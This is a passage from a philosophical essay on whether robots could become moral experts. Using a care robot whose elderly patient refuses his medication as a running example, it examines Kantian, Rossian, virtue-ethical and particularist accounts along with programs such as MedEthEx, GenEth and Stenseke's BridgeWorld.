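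The worst difficulty comes earlier, when the robot states its maxim. Suppose it describes the act as "hiding medicine in a heart patient's porridge on a Tuesday when his daughter is at a school play". That maxim passes, because the situation is so rare that everyone could act on it without making patients suspicious. If the robot describes the act as "putting things in a patient's food without telling him", the maxim may fail, but that description also covers adding salt, so the test may rule that out too. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe complained in 1958 that Kant's test is useless unless we know which descriptions of an act are relevant.

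Kantians can reply that a maxim is the principle the agent is really acting on. If the robot would also hide the tablets on a Wednesday, Tuesday is not part of its maxim. This is a good reply, and it may even favour machines. People deceive themselves about their motives, but engineers could in principle inspect an explicitly programmed robot and see which features affect its choice. But the reply doesn't remove the need for judgment. If somebody had programmed the robot to treat Tuesdays differently, Tuesday would be part of its maxim, and we would need another way to explain why the day shouldn't matter.

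*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a logic for the test that takes account of the agent's purposes. Olson points out that many systems are built on axioms like "do not harm", which leave purposes out and assume that we can list our moral intuitions in advance. Purposes matter because a carer who hides tablets to keep a man alive has a different maxim from one who does it to finish her shift early. Even with a better logic, someone must still supply the right description of the act.

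Some maxims fail Kant's test in another way. He thought we can imagine a world in which nobody helps anybody, but that none of us could rationally will it, because each of us will sometimes need help. A robot that needed nothing could perhaps will such a world consistently. It should therefore ask what the people around it could will, which requires understanding their needs.

Even a robot that performed the test perfectly would often not know what to do, because the test only determines which maxims one may act on. For example, the robot could ask the old man why he is refusing, come back in an hour or ring the clinic. All three would probably pass, so the robot would still have to choose between them.

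### Is it wrong to build a Kantian robot?

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that building a Kantian robot conflicts with Kantian ethics. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, calls Tonkens's challenge "seemingly impossible" to meet because the robot must be rational and free, as Kant requires of a moral agent, but machine ethicists also want it to be perfectly ethical. A free agent can choose to do wrong. If the robot is a rational being and its makers remove that choice to make it serve them better, they seem to be treating it merely as a means, which Kant forbids.

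Tonkens's charge has force only if the robot really is a rational and free being, since using a mere tool as a means wrongs nobody. Even if he is right, the makers' wrongdoing doesn't affect the quality of the robot's judgment. A surgeon whose parents had her only to secure an inheritance may still be an excellent surgeon. If Tonkens is right, a good Kantian robot might correctly judge that nobody should have built it.

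Kant thought, however, that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, which an unfree machine could not do. If he was right, a robot might become an expert judge of what duty requires without its own acts ever having moral worth.

### Ross's seven duties

Anderson and colleagues rejected both utilitarianism and Kant's theory. They think any theory with one absolute principle ignores conflicts between obligations, and they prefer Ross's theory. Ross listed seven duties: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm, and improving oneself. He called them *prima facie* duties, meaning that each is a real obligation but a stronger one can override it.

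The old man's robot could easily face a conflict between duties. It may have promised his daughter that it would ring her if he missed a dose, and promised him that it wouldn't. Anderson and colleagues read Ross as holding that the duty to avoid harm is stronger than the duty to do good, but he gives no general method for settling conflicts and tells us to use our intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that relying on intuition would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. A program also has no intuition, so somebody would have to give it a substitute.

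A simple substitute is to rank the duties. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) describe a system that uses a version of Ross's theory with a complete ranking of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". The system picks the act that is least unethical by that ranking, but it relies on outside sources to identify which principles each act would breach. Charisi and colleagues add that programmers can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. If a programmer defined "harm" as physical injury, for example, the robot would miss the old man's humiliation.

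### A program for refused treatment

Anderson and colleagues tried to use ethicists' verdicts to learn how duties weigh against each other. Their program MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are to avoid harm, to do good (here, by improving the patient's quality of life) and to respect autonomy.

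A person scores both options on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A fully autonomous decision must rest on sufficient understanding and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fears.

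In one published case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 for preventing harm, +2 for quality of life and −1 for respecting autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicists concluded that the health worker should accept his decision because it is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

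MedEthEx learned from this case and three others. In the table, each number is the score for trying again minus the score for accepting, so a positive number favours trying again.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm | Quality of life | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| Relief from a virus's symptoms, false rumours | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
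| Chemotherapy to live a few months longer, denial that he has cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Removal of a large facial growth, apparent depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

No fixed ranking of the three duties yields all four verdicts. Autonomy favours accepting in every case, so ranking it first gives the wrong answer in the chemotherapy and facial growth cases. Ranking either of the other duties first gives the wrong answer in the antibiotic case.

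Giving each duty a weight and adding up the weighted scores doesn't work either. Let the weights be *h* for harm, *q* for quality of life and *a* for autonomy. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2*h* + 2*q* > 2*a*, so *h* + *q* must exceed *a*. The antibiotic verdict requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*q*, so *a* must exceed *h* + *q* by more than a third. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. From the chemotherapy case to the antibiotic case, the harm and benefit double and the autonomy score rises by only half, yet the verdict changes in autonomy's favour. The ethicists evidently treated a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

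MedEthEx therefore learned a set of alternative conditions using inductive logic programming, which searches for a rule that fits all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. The researchers made the incorrect examples by swapping the two options in each case. The learned rule is to try again if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in his life, and otherwise to accept it. There are 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy), and the four examples were enough to settle the other 14. Under this rule, the decision is accepted in 11 of the 18 cases, and the other seven call for trying again.

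Suppose that missing his dose would probably do the old man some harm but wouldn't otherwise affect his quality of life. If he is refusing because he is frightened, his decision isn't fully autonomous, and the rule requires trying again. If he has thought about it and doesn't want the tablets, the rule requires accepting his refusal. The answer therefore depends on whether he is frightened, which MedEthEx can't find out by looking at him. Instead, its user answers a series of questions, and it works out the scores from the answers.

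Some of the scores contain moral judgments as well as facts. The man who refuses medicine because he believes false rumours about it is scored as less than fully autonomous, while the man who refuses because his religion forbids it is scored as fully autonomous. An atheist doctor might think that both are acting on a false belief. There are good reasons to treat them differently, such as the place of religion in a person's life, but the program receives only a 1 or a 2, not those reasons. The rule it learns is sensible, but a competent nurse could memorise it quickly, and most of the expertise lies in producing the scores.

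### GenEth and its test

Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* (2014) is a successor that isn't limited to medicine and doesn't start with a list of duties. An ethicist gives it examples of a dilemma between two acts, specifying which features matter, how strongly each is present and which act is right. GenEth then infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. It reports a contradiction if two examples have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts. Either one of the verdicts is wrong, or the ethicist left out a relevant feature or measured one too coarsely.

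GenEth starts from a rule that endorses every answer. It then raises the minimum scores that the rule requires until no wrong answer is endorsed, and adds an alternative condition whenever this excludes a right one. In one application, it learned when an automated system should take control of a car. In the first example, a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the system should leave him alone. The two options differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, so the first rule is to respect it. In the second example, a driver keeps drifting out of his lane for no visible reason, and the system should take over. The revised rule favours keeping the car in its lane, and leaves the driver in control when doing so makes no difference to lane-keeping. After six examples, the rule also prevents speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life, as when he is taking a passenger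 to hospital.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the system's. The ethicist who agreed with the system least often still did so on 75% of the questions. The most contested of the four subjects was refused treatment, which is the problem the old man's robot faces.

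The 88% figure calls for some caution because about 60% of the questions were cases on which GenEth had been trained, and one of the five ethicists, who agreed with the system every time, worked on the project. Without that ethicist's answers, the agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. This is still a good result for such a simple method, since each dilemma has two options and tossing a coin would give about 50%.

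But the test could not have shown that GenEth judged better than the ethicists. GenEth gave the majority answer on all 28 questions, and because each question had only two options, no other set of answers could have scored higher than 123. A machine that correctly rejected a mistaken majority view would have scored lower. GenEth's answers also exactly matched those of the project's own ethicist, so on these questions it reproduced that person's judgment without improving on it.

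### Can a machine trained by ethicists judge better than they do?

A machine that learns from several ethicists could judge cases better than any one of them. Suppose five ethicists each judge 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority will then be right about 94% of the time, and a machine that learned from the majority could match that. But ethicists read the same books and often share biases, and taking a majority doesn't correct the mistakes they share.

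A machine could also help ethicists improve their own views. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes John Rawls's method, in which ethicists generalise from intuitions about particular cases, test the generalisation on further cases, and repeat. A program can help with the testing by comparing every verdict with every other and finding conflicts that a person would overlook. The ethicist must still decide which of two conflicting verdicts to give up, but learning of the conflict may lead her to realise that one was wrong. She would then judge better than before, and so would the machine once it had learned from her correction.

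If two duties conflict in a new way, the machine can extend the pattern of earlier verdicts. But it has no final score to check the result against, unlike a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself. Particularists would add that the pattern may not hold in the new case, because a duty's weight can change with context.

Anderson and Anderson accept such a limit, holding that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. This is prudent, but it would exclude robots from many of the cases in which people most want an expert. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that choosing not to act is also a moral decision. If the robot does nothing because ethicists disagree about the old man's tablets, he misses his dose.

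In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues present a later program that advises on a range of dilemmas in medical institutions, and explain why choosing a moral theory for it was difficult. If Ross was right, a machine trained in this way could become an expert relative to the general public, and perhaps relative to a tired ethicist, wherever someone can score the case properly, but a robot alone in a kitchen with a frightened man would have to score the case itself.

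## If virtue ethics is correct: practical wisdom, habit and character

MedEthEx can apply its rule only after someone has scored how autonomous a patient's refusal is. On Aristotle's account, the ability to judge this is a large part of moral expertise. When a frightened man refuses his tablets, a moral expert can see what to do and wants to do it. Because her character is settled, her judgment and motivation stay consistent over time.

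The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse defines an act as right if and only if it is what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances (quoted in Stenseke 2021, *Artificial virtuous agents*). By this definition, an agent who isn't virtuous can still act rightly. Aristotle remarked that people may do just things without being just, for instance when they obey the law out of ignorance or for some ulterior motive. So a robot with no virtues could be an expert judge, in Driver's sense, if it could reliably tell what a virtuous person would do. Many Aristotelians doubt that anything could tell this reliably without being virtuous.

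### What Aristotle's expert has

Aristotle called a person with practical wisdom a *phronimos*. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, describe practical wisdom as the intellectual power to discern correctly what to do in a particular situation. Good character is a matter of emotion, and someone who has it consistently reacts to events with the right feelings and has a general desire to act well. What Aristotelians call full moral virtue combines practical wisdom and good character with a little cleverness for carrying out what one has decided to do.

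In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm character. We can therefore ask whether a robot has discernment, the right motivation and a stable character. A person can have some of these without the others. A con man may see at once that an old man is frightened and exploit his fear. A kind grandson may want to help but make things worse by ringing his mother. A carer may see the fear and want to ease it, but only on days when she has slept.

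A robot has goals, in the sense that its programming favours some outcomes over others. Whether this counts as wanting anything depends partly on whether wanting requires feeling. Aristotle distinguished the virtuous person from the merely self-controlled one, who does the right thing while wishing she could do something else. Whether or not it feels anything, a care robot resembles the virtuous person in this respect, because it has no contrary desires and so needs no self-control. But this doesn't show that it cares about the person it looks after, since a thermostat has no contrary desires either.

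A stable character looks easier for machines to have. A robot's learned dispositions are stored numbers, which don't change with tiredness or mood. But an update from the manufacturer can change them completely, whereas Aristotle thought a settled character was hard to lose. He also thought that we become just by doing just acts, as we learn the lyre by playing it. Suppose a manufacturer copies an experienced robot's dispositions into a new one. The new robot has practised nothing, but it would act just as the experienced one would. It seems more natural to see practice as the way people acquire a character than as part of what a character is. If so, the new robot's lack of practice doesn't matter much.

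Stenseke describes an experiment in which participants made weaker moral attributions to AIs than to humans but still viewed the AIs as having a moral character. He thinks this might be reason enough to welcome such machines into our moral community. The finding is weak evidence that the machines have a character, since people also attribute traits like stubbornness to their cars.

### The nice teenager

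Discernment is the most disputed of the three requirements. Hursthouse suggested thinking about what a morally mature adult has that nice children and nice adolescents lack. They all mean well, but the young ones don't yet reliably see what meaning well requires in the case in front of them. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could become as good as a nice teenager. It could learn from a large collection of praiseworthy decisions and respond suitably to new situations, acting as if it had the right feelings although it had none. They think no machine will get further than that. Their argument runs as follows:

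1. Full moral virtue requires practical wisdom.
2. Exercising practical wisdom is neither following rules nor generalising from earlier cases.
3. Everything a computer does comes from rules that somebody coded, from heuristics used in its training, or from a probability distribution over its training examples.
4. So no computer can have practical wisdom, or full moral virtue.

They insist that the trouble isn't the length or complexity of the rule. There is a very short one, "do what the *phronimos* would do", which helps nobody who isn't already wise. Practical circumstances are particular and always changing, so a wise person has to know when to break a rule and what to do instead. (Particularists agree, and go further.)

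Most of Groff and Symons's examples are conflicts between values. In one, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but then gets the chance to see Primus, a rock band he has wanted to see live all his life. The concert is too far away for him to get back that night. Groff and Symons think that at least some of us would forgive him for going. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, and they expect a machine to be just as unable to rank the two considerations. In medicine, respect for a particular patient sometimes matters more than fairness across a population, and sometimes less. Engineers could train a system on examples of respect and on examples of fairness, but it would still need a way to decide which to apply. If they added a third training set to settle that, its results might need ranking too.

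This regress is less threatening than it looks. A wise nurse learned how respect and fairness compare from cases that involved both, not from a separate faculty for ranking them, and a machine can learn from such cases too. MedEthEx learned from four examples when respect for autonomy should give way, although only within one narrow kind of dilemma. Groff and Symons also mention Sparrow, a chatbot that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2022 to follow rules against lying, stereotyping and so on, and which had no way to decide between its rules when they conflicted. But a limit of one early chatbot can't show that every trained system will have the same limit.

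So the argument depends on its second premise. On a weaker reading, the premise says that a wise person doesn't reach her verdicts by looking up a rule or estimating frequencies. This is plausible, but a machine might reach the same verdicts by another route. To show that machines can't judge as well as she does, Groff and Symons need the stronger claim that no process made up of regular steps could produce her verdicts.

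They argue that practical wisdom is a power whose exercise cannot, by definition, be described as a regular sequence of any kind. In their view, anyone who believes in practical wisdom must reject the common philosophical view that causation reduces to laws or regularities, whether strict or probabilistic.

The argument depends mostly on this commitment, which is a large one. Stenseke points out that a neuron follows something like a rule, since it either fires fully or doesn't fire at all. Yet the activity of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain somehow enables a person to act wisely. If regular parts can produce wisdom in a brain, then being made of regular parts doesn't rule out wisdom in a computer. Groff and Symons could reply that wisdom is a new power, beyond the behaviour of the neurons, but they would then need a further reason to think that no such power could arise in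 an artificial network. They concede that little of their argument will be conclusive for a Kantian or a utilitarian. It may not be conclusive for a virtue ethicist either, if she thinks that brains obey the same laws as everything else.

Even if Groff and Symons are right, a robot with the morals of a nice teenager that never got tired might do better than many adults. Expertise is comparative, and Aristotle thought that busy or distracted adults, like the young, were often incapable of good deliberation. On most mornings the old man needs only someone patient and honest. Groff and Symons say, however, that we would hesitate to let a person with only this level of judgment make high-risk decisions in medicine or war. They also expect machines to share other faults of teenagers, such as black-and-white thinking and conformism, because machine learning is designed to produce outputs that are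 typical of the training data. This last worry doesn't depend on their metaphysics, and it is serious because a moral expert has to be better than typical.

### Making things and doing things

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, begin a different Aristotelian argument with voluntary action rather than with rules or data. Aristotle defined voluntary action as action that originates in the agent when she knows the particulars of what she is doing. Moral praise and blame apply to voluntary actions, and moral agents are the beings that can perform them.

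Sison and Redín argue that a machine can't be virtuous because it can't act voluntarily. Voluntary action requires a will and an understanding of one's purpose that both come from within the agent. A machine gets its power, instructions and goals from outside. It can find efficient means to a goal but can't choose the goal. They add that a being unable to behave badly is probably not acting voluntarily, so Moor's angelic robots, which can't behave badly, would have no virtue on this view.

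Aristotle distinguished action (*praxis*) from production (*poiesis*). Production aims at a separate object, and we judge the object. A good chair is good whether a person or a machine made it. With an action, it matters how and why the agent does it. If a rich man gives money to the poor as a publicity stunt, the poor receive the same amount, but he hasn't been generous. Sison and Redín classify robots as instruments of production, so robots don't act in Aristotle's sense. A robot that gets the right tablets to the right patient shows technical excellence, but any moral credit belongs to the people behind it.

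The weak point is the phrase "from outside". People's goals also come from outside, in that nobody chooses her genes or her parents, and Aristotle put great weight on upbringing. A nurse whose mother taught her to care about the sick still acts voluntarily. So the test must be whether the goal now belongs to the agent, wherever it came from. Sison and Redín answer that only a living thing can have goals of its own. In their view, plants and animals feed, grow and reproduce from an internal principle that Aristotle called the soul, and human beings can also use reason to direct themselves towards a flourishing life. They admit that the soul is "empirically unverifiable", but they think that without it we couldn't distinguish the living from the nonliving.

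This argument doesn't depend on belief in a soul. Nothing seems to go well or badly for a robot, so it is hard to see what could be at stake for it in the old man's kitchen. But the argument is about agency, and a machine that wasn't an agent might still judge well. Aristotle would disagree, because he thought nobody could be practically wise without being good. A villain can be clever, but his vices distort his view of which ends are worth pursuing. A con man sees the old man's fear as a chance to exploit him, while a good carer sees it as a reason to be gentle. A machine would have no vices to distort its view, but it is harder to say whether it could see the fear as a reason at all. If it couldn't, its lack of a will would also limit its judgment.

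Ryan Tonkens, who argued that Kantians shouldn't build Kantian robots, makes a parallel argument about virtue ethics in *Out of Character* (2012). Sison and Redín report that he concedes a good deal about the possibility of virtuous machines. He objects that people would build them only to perform particular tasks, which would violate the machines' autonomy and so be unjust. Since a virtuous person doesn't act unjustly, the makers would be breaking the ethics they had designed the machines to follow.

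Like the Kantian version, this argument works only if the machine is the kind of being that can be wronged. A robot can be treated unjustly only if it has a will of its own, and a mere instrument has none. So Tonkens can't be right that makers do a robot an injustice if Sison and Redín are right that the same robot is a mere instrument.

The reply to Tonkens's argument about Kant, that a maker's wrongdoing doesn't spoil the robot's judgment, is weaker under virtue ethics. Aristotle thought people acquire good character from good teachers, and a robot's makers are its first teachers. If no virtuous engineer would build a virtuous machine, any such machine's first teachers would lack virtue. Still, pupils sometimes surpass their teachers. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, suggests that a pupil may have better judgment or a stronger will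 than the teacher, and that one can learn from immoral people how not to be like them.

### Virtue as something a network learns

People who hope to build virtuous machines usually start from habituation. Aristotle's learner acts in one case after another, gets corrected and gradually becomes someone who responds well, without being given a theory. Artificial neural networks are trained in a similar way. The philosopher Julia Annas compares becoming virtuous to acquiring a practical skill, such as farming or playing the piano, through active and intelligent practice.

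Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, whose virtuous machine Bauer wanted to replace with a utilitarian one, developed this comparison furthest on paper. In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), they call their view moral dispositional functionalism. It is functionalist because it defines a virtue by its role in producing behaviour, whatever the virtue is made of. On this view, a robot has courage if it is disposed to notice danger to others and accept reasonable risks to help them, even without a pounding heart.

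Their method combines neural networks with simulated evolution. As Stenseke describes it, a program starts with a population of networks and tests how well each handles moral problems. It keeps the fitter ones and varies their connection strengths, ways of learning and wiring. After many generations, the surviving network should have a small set of virtues that lets it solve many problems. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, the machine learns from data about typical human behaviour to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. In a new situation, it is supposed to predict behaviour consistent with its training set.

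Stenseke is sympathetic to the plan but finds it impractical. The search would be enormous, the definition of fitness is unclear, and the published results are fragments of an experiment in which networks learned to spot anomalies in moral data. The choice of data is a deeper problem for building a moral expert, because a machine that learned typical behaviour perfectly would overlook the shy patient, as people typically do.

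One remedy, which several researchers have proposed, is for machines to learn from the best people instead of typical ones. This is closer to Aristotle's view. One group formalised a version in which a machine takes another agent as a moral exemplar if that agent's actions repeatedly trigger something like admiration. But somebody has to decide who the exemplars are, and people disagree about this. It is circular to define the virtues as the traits of exemplars and exemplars as people with the virtues. Bauer also objects that a machine that only imitates people will be no better than they are.

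Stenseke wants to avoid the circle by using Aristotle's idea of *eudaimonia*, usually translated as flourishing. If a machine has a goal, its virtues are the traits that help it reach that goal. He takes from Coleman the idea that robots should have virtues suited to their own function rather than copies of ours. A companion robot for the elderly needs patience and discretion, which would be of little use to a self-driving truck. This is sensible engineering, and it fits Aristotle's remark that a thing's good lies in performing its function well. But a robot burglar would also have traits that helped it perform its function. Such traits are moral virtues only if the function is good, and the machine's designers choose the function.

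### BridgeWorld

Stenseke found that none of the ethical machines surveyed by Tolmeijer and colleagues focused mainly on virtue ethics. In his 2022 paper, he presented what he called the first technical implementation of artificial virtuous agents.

Stenseke's design has six parts. An input network classifies the situation and passes it to the relevant virtue network, such as the one for courage. That network selects an action, and the agent performs it. An outcome network then classifies the result, and a reward system, which represents *eudaimonia*, compares it with the agent's goal. A learning system, which Stenseke names after practical wisdom, strengthens the virtue if the action brought the agent closer to that goal and weakens it if not.

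The agents live in BridgeWorld, a simulated group of islands. A hundred of them share a central island surrounded by four others, only one of which has food at a time. Every day, each agent crosses a bridge to look for it. On each crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, and it survives only if another agent on that bridge rescues it. Agents can also ask where the food is and get a true or false answer, and hungry agents can beg. Honesty, courage and generosity determine how agents respond. Each is a number from −1 to +1, with Aristotle's mean at 0. Courage, for instance, runs from cowardice at −1 to recklessness at +1.

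Whenever an agent falls into the stream in BridgeWorld, the simulation draws a stream level between −1 and +1. A rescue always succeeds at −1 and always fails at +1, and if it fails, both agents drown. A passing agent attempts the rescue if its courage is higher than the stream level. Suppose that nobody else on the bridge will help. If the agent walks on, one of the two survives, whereas if it attempts the rescue, either both survive or neither does. Trying therefore saves more lives on average when it is more likely than not to succeed, which is when the stream level is below 0. An agent whose courage is exactly 0 attempts only those rescues. So if the aim is to save lives, the best amount of courage in BridgeWorld is the mean between cowardice and recklessness.

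Stenseke compared agents with different goals. Selfish agents counted an action as a success if it protected them. Others sought praise and avoided blame, and a hybrid group combined selfish and selfless goals. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same goal. A comparison group learned nothing, but in every run, including theirs, most of the agents that replaced the dead had virtues averaged from two others. The figures are mean death rates after 1,000 cycles, over ten repetitions, and lower is better.

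| Goal | Learning alone | Learning and copying exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless combined | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The best groups had a death rate about a quarter lower than the agents that didn't learn, which drifted towards cowardice because the most self-sacrificing among them tended to die before they could pass on their virtues. Praise and blame helped surprisingly little, improving on no learning by less than half the standard deviation of the no-learning runs. Stenseke explains that praise encouraged reckless rescues and excessive giving. This should interest Aristotelians, who rely on praise and blame to bring up children. Imitating exemplars helps only if the learner already knows what to admire. It made selfish agents much worse, since they copied whoever was best at being selfish.

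Stenseke considers the objection that his agents are really consequentialists rather than virtuous agents, because they learn from outcomes. He answers that the agents' actions come from their character, even though outcomes shape that character. The reply is fair, although Railton's sophisticated consequentialist could say the same. Stenseke also grants that he measured success by counting deaths, a crude utilitarian standard. If virtue ethics is correct, a low death rate is at best a sign that the agents are living well together.

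A more basic limitation is that an agent in BridgeWorld never has to work out whether a situation calls for courage or for honesty, because Stenseke connected each type of event to one virtue in advance. The agent also receives the danger of the stream as a number. Two virtues never conflict, which Stenseke lists among the simplifications. On Aristotle's account, we use practical wisdom to recognise what a situation calls for and to settle such conflicts. The part of the program named after practical wisdom forms habits instead, which Groff and Symons had already granted a machine might do.

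The experiment therefore supports optimism about habituation but does not help settle the dispute about discernment. Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), still recommends building moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work. For the old man's robot, this would mean learning from many mornings with many patients whose fear nobody has labelled in advance.

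### From novice to expert

Whether habits could amount to expertise depends on what experts do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, gave an influential answer in *Mind over Machine* (1986), which describes five stages in learning a skill. Their examples include driving and chess, but we can also apply the stages to a carer.

A *novice* carer applies rules to features that she can recognise without experience, such as "if a patient refuses his medicine, record it and offer it again in an hour". An *advanced beginner* has met enough patients to notice things that nobody defined for her, such as the difference between a sulky refusal and a frightened one. A *competent* carer has too much to notice, so she chooses a plan for what to attend to, and she feels responsible for how it turns out. A *proficient* carer no longer has to choose what to attend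 to. She notices the patient's fear as soon as she comes in, though she still has to think about what to do. An *expert* immediately sees what to do as well. She sits down, says nothing about the tablets for a while, and may be unable to explain why.

The Dreyfuses supported this with a test in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, had to add numbers read out at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own, which suggests that he wasn't working out his moves by conscious analysis. The Dreyfuses later extended the model to ethics, arguing that a morally mature person mostly responds well without deliberating.

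The Dreyfuses were criticizing the artificial intelligence of their time, when engineers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning the answers into rules. They argued that a specialist who has to state her rules goes back to the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses, so a program that follows them will be competent at best. A care robot built by interviewing a hospital's wisest nurse would follow the rules she learned as a student.

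As a prediction about results, this was too pessimistic in some fields. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using coded evaluations and a vast search. This shows that a machine can match an expert without using her method. But nobody knows how to use this kind of search to work out how to comfort a frightened man.

The argument in its original form does not apply to systems that learn from examples. A network adjusts itself until its responses fit the cases, without anyone interviewing the expert or writing down her rules, and in this respect it is more like the fifth stage than the first. In a 1988 paper, *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain*, the Dreyfuses were more hopeful about networks than about programmed rules, but they raised a new difficulty. Any set of examples is consistent with many generalisations. If every frightened patient in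 the training data happened to be in a hospital bed, for example, a network might learn to be gentle with people in beds rather than with people who are frightened. To generalise as we would, a network has to share our sense of which cases are alike, and the Dreyfuses thought this might require human needs, emotions and even a body like ours.

The skill model also changes how much Groff and Symons's proposed limit on machines matters. They contrast wisdom with "the moral equivalent of muscle memory", which they grant a machine might have. On the Dreyfus model, such trained responses, refined over thousands of cases, are most of what an expert has. If that is right, the nice teenager and the wise nurse differ mainly in experience, and a robot could gain experience faster than any nurse, provided that somebody could tell it when it had gone wrong. If Groff and Symons are right, the nurse shows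 her wisdom in cases her experience has not prepared her for. For example, the old man may one day refuse his tablets for a reason no patient has given before, and the robot would then have to judge whether it was a good one.

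## If particularism is correct: judgment without general principles

Aristotelians think that a wise carer must sometimes break her rules. Particularists go further and doubt that there are any true moral rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* calls Aristotle the "forefather" of particularism, because he held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part and that "judgment depends on perception". The philosopher Marcello Guarini points out that the particularist Jonathan Dancy thinks moral questions have right answers, and denies only that we need principles to find them. So if particularism is correct, there are still right answers for a moral expert to find.

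Particularists can accept some general statements. If "murder" means wrongful killing, murder is always wrong, but as Väyrynen observes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, this is trivial. It can't help anyone decide whether a particular killing was murder. Particularists reject principles with real content, such as "killing always counts against an act". Generalists think such principles exist and that good judgment depends on them.

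### How a reason can change sides

Dancy's case for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. On the opposite view, atomism, a feature always counts in the same way, just as a kilogram of flour adds a kilogram whatever else is on the scales.

In one of Dancy's examples, a man borrows a book from a friend and then discovers that the friend had stolen it from a library. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him. Dancy thinks that in this case it is no reason at all, not even one outweighed by the library's claim. In a non-moral example, something looks red to you, which is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is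 blue.

In *Moral Artifacts*, Jun Kyung You retells a case of Dancy's. A man injures a woman with his car, visits her in hospital and pays for special care, and we approve. But if he is doing all this to seduce her away from her partner, his behaviour looks worse the more trouble he takes. Dancy was arguing against R. M. Hare, who thought that anyone who approves of one act must approve of others like it in the relevant respects. We could add "unless he is trying to seduce her" to our original reasons for approving, but we hadn't thought of that condition when we approved. We would also have to add "unless he only wants to avoid a lawsuit", and so on.

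Similarly, the old man's daughter wants to be told about missed doses, which is normally a reason to ring her. But if she is collecting evidence that he can't live alone, so that she can sell his house, her wish may be a reason not to.

Generalists can reply that these examples pick out the wrong feature. We approved of making amends, which the seducer isn't doing. In the book case, the relevant feature is returning things to people who are entitled to them, and the thief was never entitled to the book. This is a good reply to both cases, though particularists will look for further cases in which the new features also count against an act instead of for it.

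People can also easily mistake a reason that has been outweighed for one that has disappeared. Guarini shows this with three versions of a story about people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit. They can escape only by killing him in the first version, only by gravely wounding him in the second, and just by asking him to make an effort in the third. If saving everyone cancelled the reason against killing, the first version would be morally like the third, in which nothing counts against what they do. But it is obviously more like the second, so killing still counts against the act, even if saving everyone justifies it.

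Holism therefore seems true of some features, such as the daughter's wish, and doubtful of others, such as killing. But if it is true of any feature, a robot can't judge well just by storing a fixed weight for each feature and adding up the weights.

### A principle with all its exceptions

Even complete holism would not rule out moral principles, because a generalist can put conditions into them, like those in MedEthEx's rule for refused treatment. If a killing in self-defence is justified, she can replace "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains.

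To get from holism to particularism, Dancy must also claim that no set of principles captures when a feature stops counting in favour of something or starts counting against it. He thinks that if holism is true, the existence of such principles would be a sort of cosmic accident. But in each of his examples we can explain why the feature's role changed: the friend was a thief, the drug reverses colours, the visitor is a seducer. These explanations apply to other thieves and other seducers, so it would not be an accident if they formed a pattern.

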